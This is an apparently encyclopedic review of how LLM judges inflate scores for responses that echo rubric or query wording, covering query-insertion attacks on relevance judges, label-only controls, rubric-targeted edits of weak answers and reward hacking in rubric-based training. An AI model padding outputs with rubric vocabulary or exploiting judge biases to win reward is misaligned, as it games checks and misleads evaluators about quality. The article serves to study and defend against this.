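# Rubric wording and inflated scores from language-model judges

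## How a judge's instructions can come to reward their own words

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to grade or compare texts. Developers use judges to score chatbots on benchmarks and to supply the reward when training new models, and testing companies use them to mark short answers and essays. A judge often works from a rubric, the written criteria that define a good response, along with any score levels and weights. A response that repeats the rubric's words may score higher for that reason alone, whether or not it meets the criteria. Few researchers have measured this effect directly, so how often it happens and how many points it adds remain uncertain.

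BLEU and ROUGE, two older automatic scores for translations and summaries, compare a machine's output with a reference text and depend heavily on the words the two share. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* that such scores miss deeper nuances and do badly on stories and instructional texts. These weaknesses helped make language models attractive as graders. A language-model judge that gave credit for shared vocabulary would bring back part of the old weakness, and the problem would be harder to notice because the judge's verdict would look as if it came from reading the text.

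### What a judge receives and what it returns

Gu and colleagues write the basic operation as

E ← P(x ⊕ C)

where x is the text to evaluate, C is the context around it (typically a prompt template), and ⊕ is whatever way of combining the two the designer has chosen. P is the language model and E is the evaluation that comes out, which may be a number, a choice or a sentence. The model receives the response and the instructions as one run of text and generates its verdict from all of it. Nothing in this design keeps the words of the instructions apart from the words of the response.

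The judge prompt is everything the judge receives: the instructions, rubric, task and response to be graded, and sometimes a reference answer or background material. A template printed in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) is fairly typical. It states the judge's role, sets out the question, the response and a list of criteria, and asks for a "yes" or "no" on each criterion with a brief justification. It includes the line "Consider semantic equivalence, not just keyword matching", so people who write judge prompts already regard word matching as a hazard. That line mainly protects responses that make the right point in other words. The template addresses responses that use the right words without making the point only in its sample "no" answer, which describes a response that mentions a related concept but doesn't address the criterion.

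*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source framework for this kind of grading, distinguishes holistic rubrics, which produce a single overall score, from analytic rubrics, which score each criterion separately. A criterion may call for a met-or-not-met decision, a level on an ordered scale, or a choice among unordered categories.

Judges usually return their results in one of three formats, which Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) compare in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. In direct scoring, the judge reads one response and scores it on a fixed scale such as 1 to 5. In pairwise comparison, it reads two responses to the same task and picks the better one. The default prompt for this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) has little rubric beyond a list of factors such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and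 depth. In the third format, which is increasingly popular, the judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and a program adds up the verdicts. HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, has 5,000 cases and 48,562 different criteria of this sort.

If every weight is positive, the score is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria. A criterion wrongly marked as met therefore raises the score by its share of the weight. In a rubric of ten equal criteria, that is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. This format also gives a response the most wording to echo, because a criterion written for one question may contain half the phrases of a plausible answer, while a word like "helpfulness" offers little to copy.

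### Rubric overlap and overlap inflation

Rubric overlap is the share of a rubric's content words that also occur in the response, in the same or an inflected form. Content words are those that carry meaning, which excludes words such as "the", "of" and "and". The measure ranges from 0 to 1 and can be applied to a whole rubric or a single criterion. Looser measures could also count synonyms.

Overlap inflation is the rise in a judge's score that rubric overlap causes when the quality of the response is unchanged.

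Suppose the task is to report whether a new drug improves patients' memory, and one rubric criterion is "acknowledges the limits of the evidence and weighs alternative explanations". This criterion has six content words (acknowledges, limits, evidence, weighs, alternative, explanations). The judge receives two responses.

- Response A: "Having acknowledged the limits of the evidence and weighed the alternative explanations, we can conclude that the drug works."
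- Response B: "Only two small trials tested the drug, and patients who took it also slept more, which could account for the gain."

The writer of response A claims to have done both things but gives no limit and no alternative explanation. The response still contains all six of the rubric's content words, counting "acknowledged" and "weighed" as forms of the rubric's verbs, so its overlap is 1. The writer of response B gives both a limit of the evidence (there were two small trials) and another possible reason for the improvement (extra sleep). That response contains none of the six words, so its overlap is 0.

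A judge that applied the criterion as its writer presumably meant it would pass B and fail A. Overlap inflation raises A's score, in the worst case enough for A to pass. The effect can occur even when B also passes, and the score then no longer separates a response that meets the criterion from one that only claims to. The pair is deliberately extreme. Most real responses mix some of the rubric's words with some of its substance, so the effect is hard to see in ordinary grading data.

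Three other effects can produce similar-looking scores. A judge that prefers length gives higher scores to longer responses, whichever words they contain. Instructions hidden in a response, such as a line demanding full marks, can raise a score if the judge obeys them, whereas overlap inflation needs no command. A judge may also reward similarity to the words and structure of a reference answer rather than those of the criteria. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this format bias in *Curse of Knowledge* and found it in judges that graded mathematics with a reference solution and no rubric.

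### Why a correlation does not settle the matter

If responses with more rubric overlap score higher, that does not prove overlap inflation, because good answers also share words with the rubric. People write rubrics with good answers in mind, and a writer who discusses the weaknesses of a body of evidence will often use the words "evidence" and "limits". Quality can therefore raise both overlap and score, creating a correlation even if the judge gives no credit for wording.

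In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) show that a meaningless cue can be correlated with either success or failure. They planted known biases in a judge, one at a time, by adding a bonus whenever a response showed a chosen feature, and then trained a model on the resulting scores. For the first 60 training steps, before the model had begun to exploit any bonus, they compared how often the feature occurred in successful and unsuccessful outputs. On an instruction-following dataset, the odds of finding the favoured words were 1.09 times as high in successful outputs as in failures. For self-praise the ratio was 0.53. Because outputs containing self-praise tended to be worse, a raw correlation between self-praise and score would have understated the judge's bias. The experimenters chose the favoured words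 themselves, so the result illustrates how a cue can be confused with quality but does not measure overlap inflation.

Some criteria are easier to meet than others, which can also make a judge seem to reward their wording. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict a judge's verdicts from the text of the criterion alone. The classifiers beat chance on both benchmarks tested. This may be because easy criteria tend to have recognisable wording. If easy criteria also use common words, which nearly every response contains, high overlap between criterion and response would go with "met" verdicts across a whole benchmark, even if the judge gave no credit for the words. Only comparing responses judged on the same criterion removes this confound.

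Bagaria and colleagues also ran such a comparison, though not on vocabulary. They kept the conversation and the criterion fixed and gave the judge two responses, one written to satisfy the criterion and one written to violate it. The judge, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, correctly reversed its verdict in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. Some pairs may have been faulty, since another small model wrote them, and a judge of that size is weak by current standards. Still, when a judge responds so little to the substance of an answer, something else could be deciding many of its verdicts, and the experiment does not identify what.

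Detecting overlap inflation requires changing the words while holding quality fixed. The most direct way is to grade the same response twice, once as it stands and once with added rubric vocabulary that contributes nothing. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, came close to this with 545 student answers from a test of personal and professional skills. Appending a sentence that named the competency under test, such as collaboration, left scores essentially unchanged, with a standardised difference (Cohen's d, in which 0.2 conventionally counts as small) of −0.01 and a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.07. A stock sentence promising a respectful and non-judgmental approach raised scores slightly, by 0.16, but they count that sentence as meaningful text, so quality was not strictly fixed.

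Their scorer also used more than a language model's judgment, because it passed features extracted by language models to a regression that they had fitted to human ratings. The added sentence named a competency but did not repeat a rubric. The result is therefore not a direct test of overlap inflation, but it is evidence that a carefully built system can ignore at least one crude form of it. It is also evidence about length, since restating the scenario made the answers 77% longer on average but barely changed the scores (d = 0.01).

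### What the effect can do to a ranking

A simple model makes the consequences easier to follow:

score = quality + k × overlap

Quality means the score the judge would give if wording added no points. Overlap runs from 0 to 1, and k is the number of points that full overlap adds, so there is no overlap inflation if k is zero. The model simplifies an equation that Wang and colleagues use, in which a judge's score is the sum of the true reward, a single term for all the judge's biases, and random noise. Overlap inflation would be part of the bias term.

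Take two systems that a judge grades on a five-point scale, with k = 0.6. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| System | Quality | Overlap | k × overlap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.2 | 0.7 | 0.42 | 3.62 |
| B | 3.4 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 3.52 |

System B is better by 0.2 points but scores 0.1 lower. In general, the weaker system scores higher whenever k times the difference in overlap exceeds the difference in quality. Here the difference in overlap is 0.5 and the difference in quality is 0.2, so any k above 0.4 reverses the order.

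A large k therefore does not by itself make a ranking wrong. If two systems echoed the rubric equally, both would gain the same amount and the better one would still score higher, although both scores would be too high as absolute measures of quality. The ranking can be wrong when one system echoes the rubric more than the other, especially if the two are close in true quality, as the leading models on a benchmark often are. Averaging over more responses reduces the noise but not this bias.

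The model is crude in at least two ways. It gives every response the same k, though a few borrowed phrases might raise the score of a poor answer more than that of an answer already near full marks. It also treats the score as continuous. When the judge returns a verdict for each criterion, the score changes only when a verdict flips, so k is better treated as a rise in the probability that the judge marks a criterion as met. Neither point changes the arithmetic of a reversal much, but both matter when estimating k from data.

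### Three possible causes

If a controlled test found that k was above zero, that result alone would not identify the cause, and different causes need different fixes. At least three causes are plausible, and they could operate together.

The judge may be checking the topic of the response instead of its claim. Response A mentions the limits of the evidence, and a judge that checked only for the topic would mark the criterion as met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on rubric scores and collected the criteria that the training judge had credited but a reference panel of stronger judges, not used in training, had unanimously rejected. They sorted 53,447 such cases by the kind of mistake, using a language model to describe each one. In 21.1% of them, the training judge had looked only for broad relevance to the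 topic. The researchers did not count the words that the responses shared with the criteria, so this is evidence for a mechanism that could cause overlap inflation, not for the inflation itself.

If topic-checking is the cause, exact words should matter little, so a paraphrase of response A that mentioned "weaknesses in the data" and "other readings" should do about as well as the original. The judge should also often keep its verdict when someone reverses a criterion's meaning but leaves its subject alone. Bagaria and colleagues reversed criteria while keeping the response fixed, and the same small judge changed its verdict as expected in 16.8% of cases for one model's responses and 32.2% for another's. These results are equally consistent with topic-checking and with a judge that gives nearly the same answer to everything, so they don't show which explanation is correct.

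The second possibility is that the rubric is at fault. Read literally, the criterion "acknowledges the limits of the evidence" is met by a response that concedes in five words that the evidence has limits, so a judge that passes the response has applied the criterion correctly. This is a risk with any presence criterion, meaning one that a response meets by containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues classified. (An absence criterion is met only when the response is free of something, such as an error or an irrelevant claim.) When a response passes this way, its score still rises without any gain in quality, so the case counts as overlap inflation, but a more accurate judge would not correct it.

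If the judge is at fault, stronger judges should disagree with it, and a reference panel should catch the error. If the rubric is at fault, stronger judges should agree with the judge, and so should a human marker told to follow the wording strictly. Changing the criterion should then remove the effect. For example, Response A would fail the criterion "names a specific limit of the evidence and says how it affects the conclusion" under any competent reading.

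The remaining candidate explanation is a halo effect, in which a good impression of one feature raises the scores given for other features. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) traces the idea to research on human raters by Thorndike in 1920 and Cooper in 1981. Rubrics contain many evaluative terms, such as "evidence", "limits" and "alternative explanations". Careful people use these terms, so a judge may treat them as a sign of general care and score the whole response higher.

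Judges show a general halo effect, which is a tendency to score different dimensions alike. When Li and colleagues altered pieces of creative writing to exploit this tendency, between 19% and 38% of the altered pieces gained at least half a point, depending on the judge, compared with 4% to 19% of unaltered ones. For essay scoring, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports a mean correlation of 0.264 between the traits a judge scored, after a statistical adjustment meant to keep real differences in ability from being mistaken for halo. Individual judges ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. The paper warns against comparing such figures across studies, because those for the same human raters ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 under one calibration and from 0.36 to 0.59 under another. Neither study isolated the rubric's vocabulary as the cause of the effect.

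A closer case is *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (2026), a study of instructions that ask a coding model to test its work severely, in the spirit of the philosopher Karl Popper. To check the judge, the study used a vocabulary-only control, a text with the labels for severity but no code or procedure. The judge gave it 10 points out of 20 on the dimensions meant to measure substance, while genuine outputs averaged 14.0. This is a poor sign, but the score comes from a single text, and the judge may give some of those 10 points to any text on the subject. A second control with neither the labels nor the substance would show how much the labels added.

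If a halo effect is at work, adding the vocabulary of one criterion should also raise scores on other criteria whose words do not appear in the response. Approving words from outside the rubric, such as "rigorous" or "nuanced", should raise scores about as much as the rubric's own words. Topic-checking predicts neither effect. A common precaution against halo effects is to grade each criterion in a separate call to the judge, as Rao and Callison-Burch's framework does by default. Separate calls stop the verdict on one criterion from influencing the next, but they don't change the response. If the borrowed words themselves create the good impression, the judge will still read them in every call.

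## Experiments that insert the query's words into irrelevant passages

The best-controlled experiments on borrowed words come from research on search engines. To compare search engines, researchers need a collection of documents, a set of queries, and labels that record how well each document answers each query. Professional assessors or crowd workers have usually supplied the labels, but this is slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use an LLM judge instead.

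In relevance labelling, the judge reads a query and a passage and returns a score from 0 to 3. *Judging the Judges* (Rahmani, Siro and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual scale. A score of 0 means that the passage has nothing to do with the query, 1 that it seems related but doesn't answer it, and 2 that it has some answer, which may be unclear or buried in other material. A score of 3 means that the passage "is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer".

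The scale is a short rubric, but the experimenters mostly took the inserted words from the query, which is the task part of the judge prompt. Their results show whether a judge gives credit for words that also appear elsewhere in its prompt, so they are closely related but indirect evidence for overlap inflation.

### A query hidden in random words

*LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2025), presented at a conference in December 2024, appears to report the first systematic test. The test used nine models from Anthropic, Cohere, Meta and OpenAI, all since superseded. The queries and passages came from the 2021 and 2022 editions of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations for which assessors at the US standards agency NIST label passages by hand.

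Each model received three prompts. The basic prompt gave the scale and asked for a number. The second also asked for an explanation, and the third asked the model to imagine writing a report and consider how useful the passage would be.

The researchers first looked at ordinary passages and found that, for all nine models, those the judge wrongly called relevant contained more of the query's words than those it correctly rejected. With GPT-4, the averages were 80% and 69%. This is only a correlation, and passages that nearly answer a query probably contain more of its words and are also harder to judge.

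A second problem with ordinary passages is that the human label may be wrong. *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval* (2026) reports that human ratings averaged 0.79, while GPT-5.1's averaged 1.03, or 1.23 when the model reasoned before answering. The paper argues that many of the model's higher ratings were correct, because the passages were relevant in ways that assessors had missed. If so, a judge's score is not necessarily wrong when it is higher than the human label.

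Alaofi and colleagues built passages whose correct score was hardly in doubt. Some consisted of 100 words drawn at random from a standard collection of American English, one for each of the 53 queries from 2021. Others were real passages that both NIST's assessors and the judge under test had labelled irrelevant. They then inserted the query into each passage, either whole at a random position or as separate words scattered through the text. Neither insertion answers the query, so a judge that scored only substance should still return 0.

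With the basic prompt, GPT-4 rated about 26% of the random-word passages (roughly 14 of 53) perfectly relevant when they contained the whole query. The percentage is imprecise with so few passages, but even a few such ratings of gibberish would be hard to excuse. In the model score = quality + k × overlap, where overlap is measured against the query and quality is set at zero, these ratings alone put the average k at nearly 0.8 points on the 3-point range. GPT-4 made this error less often when the query's words were scattered, and also less often with either of the other two prompts.

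The real passages produced more errors but smaller ones, since most of the raised scores were only 1. Some of those 1s may be correct, because the scale is loosely worded. A 1 is for a passage that "seems related" to the query, and a passage on a neighbouring subject arguably does seem related once the query is inserted. But no reading of the scale justifies a 3 for random words.

Most of the other models were also susceptible to some degree, but GPT-4o was highly resistant, particularly with random words. Passage length made no consistent difference, except that GPT-4 made more errors on longer passages. If the judge were responding to the density of query words, longer passages should have weakened the effect, because the query still appeared only once.

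Ordinary validation would not have reliably caught this problem. Developers usually check a judge by measuring its agreement with human labels, often with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Across the 27 combinations of model and prompt, kappa had a correlation of −0.678 with the average error on the inserted-query tests. Judges that agreed more with humans tended to make smaller errors, but agreement accounts for only about 46% of the variation in error (the square of the correlation). The basic prompt did well on agreement with human labels despite doing badly on the inserted-query tests.

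### An answer without the words, and the words without an answer

Inserting a query into a passage adds the query's subject as well as its words, so a judge might be responding to the subject rather than the words. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, tried to separate the two. They took passages from the 2019 and 2020 TREC collections that both human assessors and the judge had labelled irrelevant, and added one sentence to the start of each. The table below shows the three versions for the query "do goldfish grow". The last column applies the wording of the scale and is not a result from the study.

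| Inserted sentence | Query's content words | Answer | Score the scale supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| "These orange cyprinids continue to increase in size throughout their lifespan under suitable conditions." | None | Yes | 2 |
| A statement that the terms "goldfish" and "grow" appear together "as an example of word grouping" | All | No | 0 |
| "do goldfish grow." | All | No | 0, or arguably 1 |

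Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote the answers in the first version, and the researchers checked each one by hand. The second version used a fixed template in which only the query's words changed. The judges were four small open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. All used variations of UMBRELA, an open-source reproduction of Microsoft Bing's relevance-labelling prompt.

Most of the models gave passages that contained the answer a 1 or a 2, and rarely a 3. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to recognise relevance when the query's words are missing. That seems too harsh, because an irrelevant passage with a one-sentence answer in front of it fits the definition of a 2 quite well. The scores of 1 are better evidence for their interpretation, although a small model might not know that a goldfish is a cyprinid.

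The models differed more on the versions without an answer:

- Gemma-3-4B scored the word-grouping sentence about as highly as the real answer. It called most of the passages that began with the bare query perfectly relevant.
- Qwen-3-8B mostly kept its score at 0 for the word-grouping sentence and was fairly resistant to the bare query.
- Mistral-7B was also fairly resistant to the bare query.

Gemma's result is the most damaging, because the model scored repeating the question higher than answering it. Length cannot explain this, since the bare query is far shorter than either of the other sentences. It is also hard to attribute to a loose scale, because no reasonable reading of the definitions ranks a repeated question above an answer.

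The bare query raised scores more than the word-grouping sentence did, although both contain all of the query's content words. This matters for how researchers measure overlap, because a count of shared words would treat the two as identical. The whole query had likewise fooled GPT-4 more often than scattered words did. A weak judge may therefore give more credit for a phrase copied intact than for the same words spread through a response. Alternatively, the wording of the template may weaken its effect by making it fairly clear that the words are there only as an example. A judge could also mistake a question at the top of a passage for a heading, and on the web the text under such a heading often does answer the question.

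The study used one family of prompts and no large model. It shows that the presence of the query's words alone can change some small judges' judgments, and that models of similar size can differ greatly in how much this affects them.

### Tests on other judges

Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, repeated the insertions with a prompt from Alaofi and colleagues' work and got mostly negative results. They tested GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1 8B on unrelated passages and on scrambled words, inserting either the whole query or its keywords up to three times and in different positions. GPT-4o gave a score of 2 or 3 to at most 1.0% of the altered passages in any condition. Llama did so for at most 5.4%, with one odd exception of 22.3% when the keywords came at the end of scrambled words.

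This fits the earlier finding that GPT-4o resisted inserted queries, and it suggests that a small judge is not always easy to fool. However, the measure counts only scores of 2 or 3, so it excludes any rise from 0 to 1, and 1 was the most common raised score when the earlier team altered real passages.

A judge that resists inserted queries can still score a passage too highly when it contains irrelevant text. When Tamber and Lin put a random, unrelated sentence at the start of relevant passages, GPT-4o still rated 53.2% of the results perfectly relevant, a score the scale reserves for passages dedicated to the query.

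In a preliminary study, *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found that the weakness persists in newer models. They inserted queries into real passages from the 2022 TREC collection and counted false positives, cases in which the judge rated a passage above its human label. Inserting the query in English raised the rate from 22% to 27% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 26% to 38% for Qwen3-32B. The paper's text gives lower starting rates (19% and 23%) than its table, which would make the increases larger. Because the study compares the same passages with and without the query, mistakes in the human labels matter less than they do in a simple count of disagreements.

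They also inserted the query in seven other languages. With GPT-OSS-20B, the false-positive rate rose to 30% when the query was in Russian or Thai, slightly above the rate for English. With Qwen3-32B, it rose to 35% for both languages, slightly below the English rate. A query in Thai shares almost no written words with its English original, apart perhaps from names and numbers, so these judges must mostly have been responding to what the inserted text was about.

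That supports topic-checking as the cause, and it means removing exact matches would not remove the problem. Shared words may still matter for some judges, as Gemma's scores suggest, but they don't appear to be necessary for inflated scores.

The size of the effect varies too much across these studies for a single estimate, probably in part because they used different kinds of passages. Passages returned by a search engine are often on a subject close to the query's, so inserting the query may be enough to make a judge call them relevant, whereas random words and unrelated passages have no apparent connection with it. None of these experiments tested the leading commercial models of 2026, so it is unclear how far those models share the weakness.

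### Human assessors

Human assessors, like LLM judges, may give credit for matching words. *How evaluator domain expertise affects search result relevance judgments* (2008) compares experts with generalists on queries that need specialist knowledge. The generalists gave shallower and less accurate ratings, disagreed more often about what the queries meant, and often seemed to give up and rely on surface features such as keyword matching. LLM judges and human assessors may both resort to word matching when the real question is too hard.

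Alaofi and colleagues cite this study and two others as evidence that word matching affects people too. The other two support this less clearly. *Crowd Worker Strategies in Relevance Judgment Tasks* uses interviews, surveys and logs of clicks and keystrokes to document the shortcuts that experienced crowd workers take to finish relevance tasks faster, but a worker can take such shortcuts and still look for the answer.

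*Understanding Reading Attention Distribution during Relevance Judgement* (2018) tracked people's eye movements as they assessed documents. Features unrelated to the query were better predictors of where people looked than features that depended on it. Attention is different from a rating, but this result gives little reason to think that people mainly scan for the query's words.

If human assessors also give credit for matching words, their labels contain some of the same error, and an LLM judge that makes the same error will agree with them more. Agreement with human labels would then partly hide the error it is supposed to expose. None of the insertion experiments asked people to label the altered passages, so they can't show whether LLM judges are more or less easily fooled than people. A paid assessor seems very unlikely to call random words a perfect answer, but a passage that almost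 answers the query and has the query in its first line could well fool some people.

### From queries to rubrics

One test by Alaofi and colleagues comes closer to rubric overlap. Instead of inserting the query, they added a sentence to the start of each passage saying that the passage was dedicated to the query and contained the exact answer. This sentence repeats, word for word, the definition of a score of 3 in the judge's scale. They describe it as an instruction to the judge, although it gives no command.

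Adding a flattering sentence to the passages had less effect than inserting the query. All the larger models except Command-R+ still gave random-word passages a 0 every time, and their errors on real irrelevant passages were fairly low. This result also fills a gap in the main experiment. GPT-4 gave random words a 0 even with the flattering sentence attached, so the high scores must have come from the inserted query and not from a tendency to score gibberish highly.

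An earlier experiment on a different kind of model had a less reassuring result. *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models* (2024) describes inserting words from the prompt's fixed template, such as "relevant: true", into passages, with neutral phrases of the same length, such as "information: baz", as controls. According to Rahmani and colleagues' summary, adding a word like "relevant" made a document more likely to count as relevant. These ranking models were trained on one fixed prompt in which such words had a special role, so the result may be weak evidence about a general-purpose LLM that reads a rubric for the first time.

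Rubrics can contain wording that resembles the definition of a 3 and wording that resembles a query. A general criterion such as "the answer is accurate and complete" is like the definition, and a response that merely claims to be accurate and complete might gain little from a strong judge. A criterion written for one question, such as "mentions that goldfish keep growing in suitable conditions", is more like a query because it names the question's subject matter. If the findings on relevance carry over, these question-specific criteria are more exposed to topic-checking. This is an inference, because none of these experiments varied the overlap with a rubric of separate criteria.

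The effect may well be smaller with rubrics. Relevance depends partly on topic, and the scale gives a point for being related, so mentioning the subject can raise a passage's score. A well-written criterion requires a particular fact or action, so mentioning the subject should not count towards it. However, a met-or-not-met verdict has no middle score for a response that only seems related.

The insertions also cannot show how much borrowed words raise an ordinary answer's score. The cause of a higher score is clear when a passage has no relevant substance, but real answers have some, and borrowed words may raise their scores less. Real text also tends to contain many of the query's words already. In the TREC passages, even those that GPT-4 correctly rejected had 69% of the query's words on average, which leaves limited room for an insertion to add more.

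## Experiments that add rubric vocabulary to weak answers

A judge that gives credit for words from a search query may not give the same credit for words from a rubric. A few researchers have come closer to testing this by giving rubric-based judges weak or empty answers that appear to meet the criteria. The cleanest test used a text containing only labels. The others changed several features of an answer at once, so they are weaker evidence about the effect of vocabulary.

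### A text made only of labels

The label-only text comes from *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?*, in which a judge gave 10 points out of 20 to a vocabulary-only control. The author, Mehmet İşcan, studied a "skill", a block of instructions that developers load into a coding model before it starts work. With this skill, the model must treat its program as a hypothesis, design severe tests that could refute it, quantify their severity, and revise before answering. İşcan wanted to know whether any improvement came from this procedure, from the structure that any set of headings imposes, or from the judge giving higher scores for words such as "falsifiability" and "severity".

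İşcan fixed the hypotheses and thresholds in a public record before collecting the data, and then built an ablation ladder, a series of versions in which each adds one component to the version before. The lowest rung has no skill. The next has only the skill's headings, and higher rungs add a numbered procedure, a formula for severity, and finally the rest of the skill. A placebo off the ladder gives general programming advice of similar length with no Popperian content. (A further version, which tells the model to look for confirmation, plays little part in the results.)

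Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded outputs on a ten-dimension rubric without knowing which version had produced them. İşcan also tested whether code written under four of the versions worked. The table combines the two sets of results, with a dash where the study gives no figure.

| Instructions | Mean rubric score (0–20) | Large model: programs that worked | Small model: problems solved within 8 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
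| No skill | 4.62 | 95.1% | 34.8% |
| Headings only | 9.11 | 95.7% | 56.7% |
| Headings and procedure | 13.22 | – | – |
| Headings, procedure and severity formula | 14.00 | – | – |
| Full skill | 14.38 | 95.7% | 56.7% |
| Placebo | – | 96.9% | 54.3% |

The vocabulary-only control scored 10 points, while genuine outputs averaged 9.11 when written with headings only and 4.62 when written with no skill. The labels alone could therefore account for the whole difference between the two averages. İşcan attributes the difference to structure, which may be right, since a model given headings probably also writes content under them, but the rubric scores don't show which explanation is correct.

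To express the size of the effect, İşcan defines a halo ratio:

halo ratio = score of the vocabulary-only control ÷ mean score of genuine outputs

The ratio here is 10 ÷ 14.0 = 0.714, where 10 is the control score and 14.0 is the mean for outputs written with the severity formula. This is just above the 0.70 threshold the study had set for declaring a halo. A control score of 9 would have given 0.643, which is below the threshold.

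The ratio is also based on a score of zero for a text with no merit, which is probably too low. If we start from the mean for outputs with no skill instead, the control gained 5.38 of a possible 9.38 points, or 57%. This figure is only a rough guide, because those outputs contained real work and the control did not. With either starting point, the judge gave the labels a large share of the credit it gave to genuine outputs.

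How far this counts as overlap inflation depends on how many of the labels also appear in the rubric. Readers can't calculate the overlap because the paper doesn't print the ten dimensions or the control text. Some overlap is very likely, since the rubric is meant to assess Popperian method and İşcan names "falsifiability" and "severity" as words it might reward. But a halo effect that didn't depend on shared words is also possible.

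When the judge graded the same outputs again, its scores were very consistent, with an intraclass correlation of 0.959 (1 is perfect agreement). Repeated grading would not have exposed the problem, because a judge that rewards labels will reward them each time.

The severity formula itself added only 0.78 points to the scores of outputs that already had headings and a procedure, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.137). This suggests that extra vocabulary matters less once an answer has substance, but the evidence is weak because those outputs probably contained much of the vocabulary already.

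### What happened when the code was run

Judged by rubric scores alone, the skill looks successful, since each addition raised the mean until it had tripled. İşcan then replaced the judge with HumanEval+, a set of 164 programming problems with about 764 automatic tests each, which a program passes or fails regardless of its vocabulary.

The large model, also Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote one program for each of 163 problems (one problem had a faulty test). All four versions scored within two percentage points of one another, and the placebo did best. The model solved 95.1% of the problems without any skill, which left little room to improve. İşcan therefore does not call the result proof of no effect.

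The small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, had plenty of room to improve, and instructions helped it a great deal. But the full skill did no better than its headings alone, and the placebo did almost as well as either. Having a structure to follow seems to have helped, while the Popperian procedure added no detectable benefit in these tests.

The gap between rubric scores and test results does not measure overlap inflation, because the two methods graded different outputs. The rubric scores come from three hand-written cases and the test results from HumanEval+. A rubric for method may also be right to give more points to an answer that documents its tests, even if the code works equally well without them. The test results do show that the rise in rubric scores was not evidence of better code, but the case for inflation depends on the vocabulary-only control.

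### Weak answers edited to suit a rubric

Li and colleagues tested many more answers, but with less control over what changed. Their benchmark, ComplexEval, includes 1,056 pairs of answers to twelve kinds of task, such as coding, translation and open questions. One answer in each pair is known to be better. A language model wrote a rubric for each kind of task, and GPT-4o-mini then edited the worse answer to raise its rubric score without making it better. The edits added padding, hedges and a few trivial facts, made the wording more formal, and left the answer's main faults in place.

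Six judges scored every answer separately, with and without the rubric in the prompt. Accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which the scores agreed with the known preference, and a gap of half a point or less counted as a tie. The last column, calculated from the other four, is the fall in accuracy with the rubric minus the fall without it.

| Judge | No rubric: before edits | No rubric: after edits | Rubric: before edits | Rubric: after edits | Extra fall with rubric |
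|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.14 | 65.01 | 66.89 | 64.42 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.24 | 67.20 | 69.78 | 66.32 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.52 | 63.64 | 70.80 | 63.53 | 3.39 |
| QwQ-32B | 68.62 | 68.67 | 70.30 | 66.51 | 3.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.32 | 71.47 | 72.72 | 69.26 | 2.61 |
| o4-mini | 73.58 | 71.25 | 74.15 | 71.11 | 0.71 |

With the rubric in the prompt, the edits lowered the judges' accuracy by 2.5 to 7.3 points. The rubric cannot explain the whole drop, because the edits also made five of the six judges less accurate when the prompt had no rubric. The edits must have made the weak answers look better in general, or perhaps made a few of them slightly better.

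All six judges lost more accuracy when the prompt included the rubric, by about two points on average. This extra loss is more informative than the overall loss. The edited answers were the same in both conditions and only the judge prompt differed, so a general preference for padding or formal prose should have affected both about equally. The extra loss is consistent with overlap inflation, but two points is only about 21 of 1,056 pairs, and some of it may be noise.

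Even a well-supported extra fall would not show that vocabulary was the cause. A judge whose rubric mentions completeness may give more credit for a trivial fact than a judge without a rubric, whether or not the answer uses any of the rubric's words. These rubrics were also general, with criteria such as factual accuracy and clarity, so they contained little subject matter to copy. The result is therefore weak evidence about criteria written for a single question, which may be more vulnerable to copied wording.

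Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, are more vulnerable than ordinary ones. They compare declines of 3.35 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.27 for DeepSeek-V3, figures that match the average of the rubric condition and a similar condition with reference answers. Adding only the rubric to the prompt lowered accuracy on edited answers by 2.21 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.88 for DeepSeek-V3. Results for the other reasoning models varied, with QwQ-32B losing 2.16 points and o4-mini only 0.14.

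The pattern disappears when comparing judges that have the rubric both before and after the edits. In that comparison, the three reasoning models lost an average of 3.4 points after the edits, and the three ordinary models lost 4.4. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 each lost 3.46. The reasoning models were also more accurate on average after the edits, so the rubric results are a poor reason to avoid them as judges.

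In the reference-answer condition, the editing model gave weak answers some of the terms, phrasing and structure of a good answer. Accuracy fell much further, by 9 to 16 points for judges that saw the reference. It also fell by 6 to 11 points for judges that did not, which suggests that imitating a good answer made the weak ones more convincing to any reader. The edits made answers resemble a reference answer rather than the criteria, so these drops do not count as overlap inflation.

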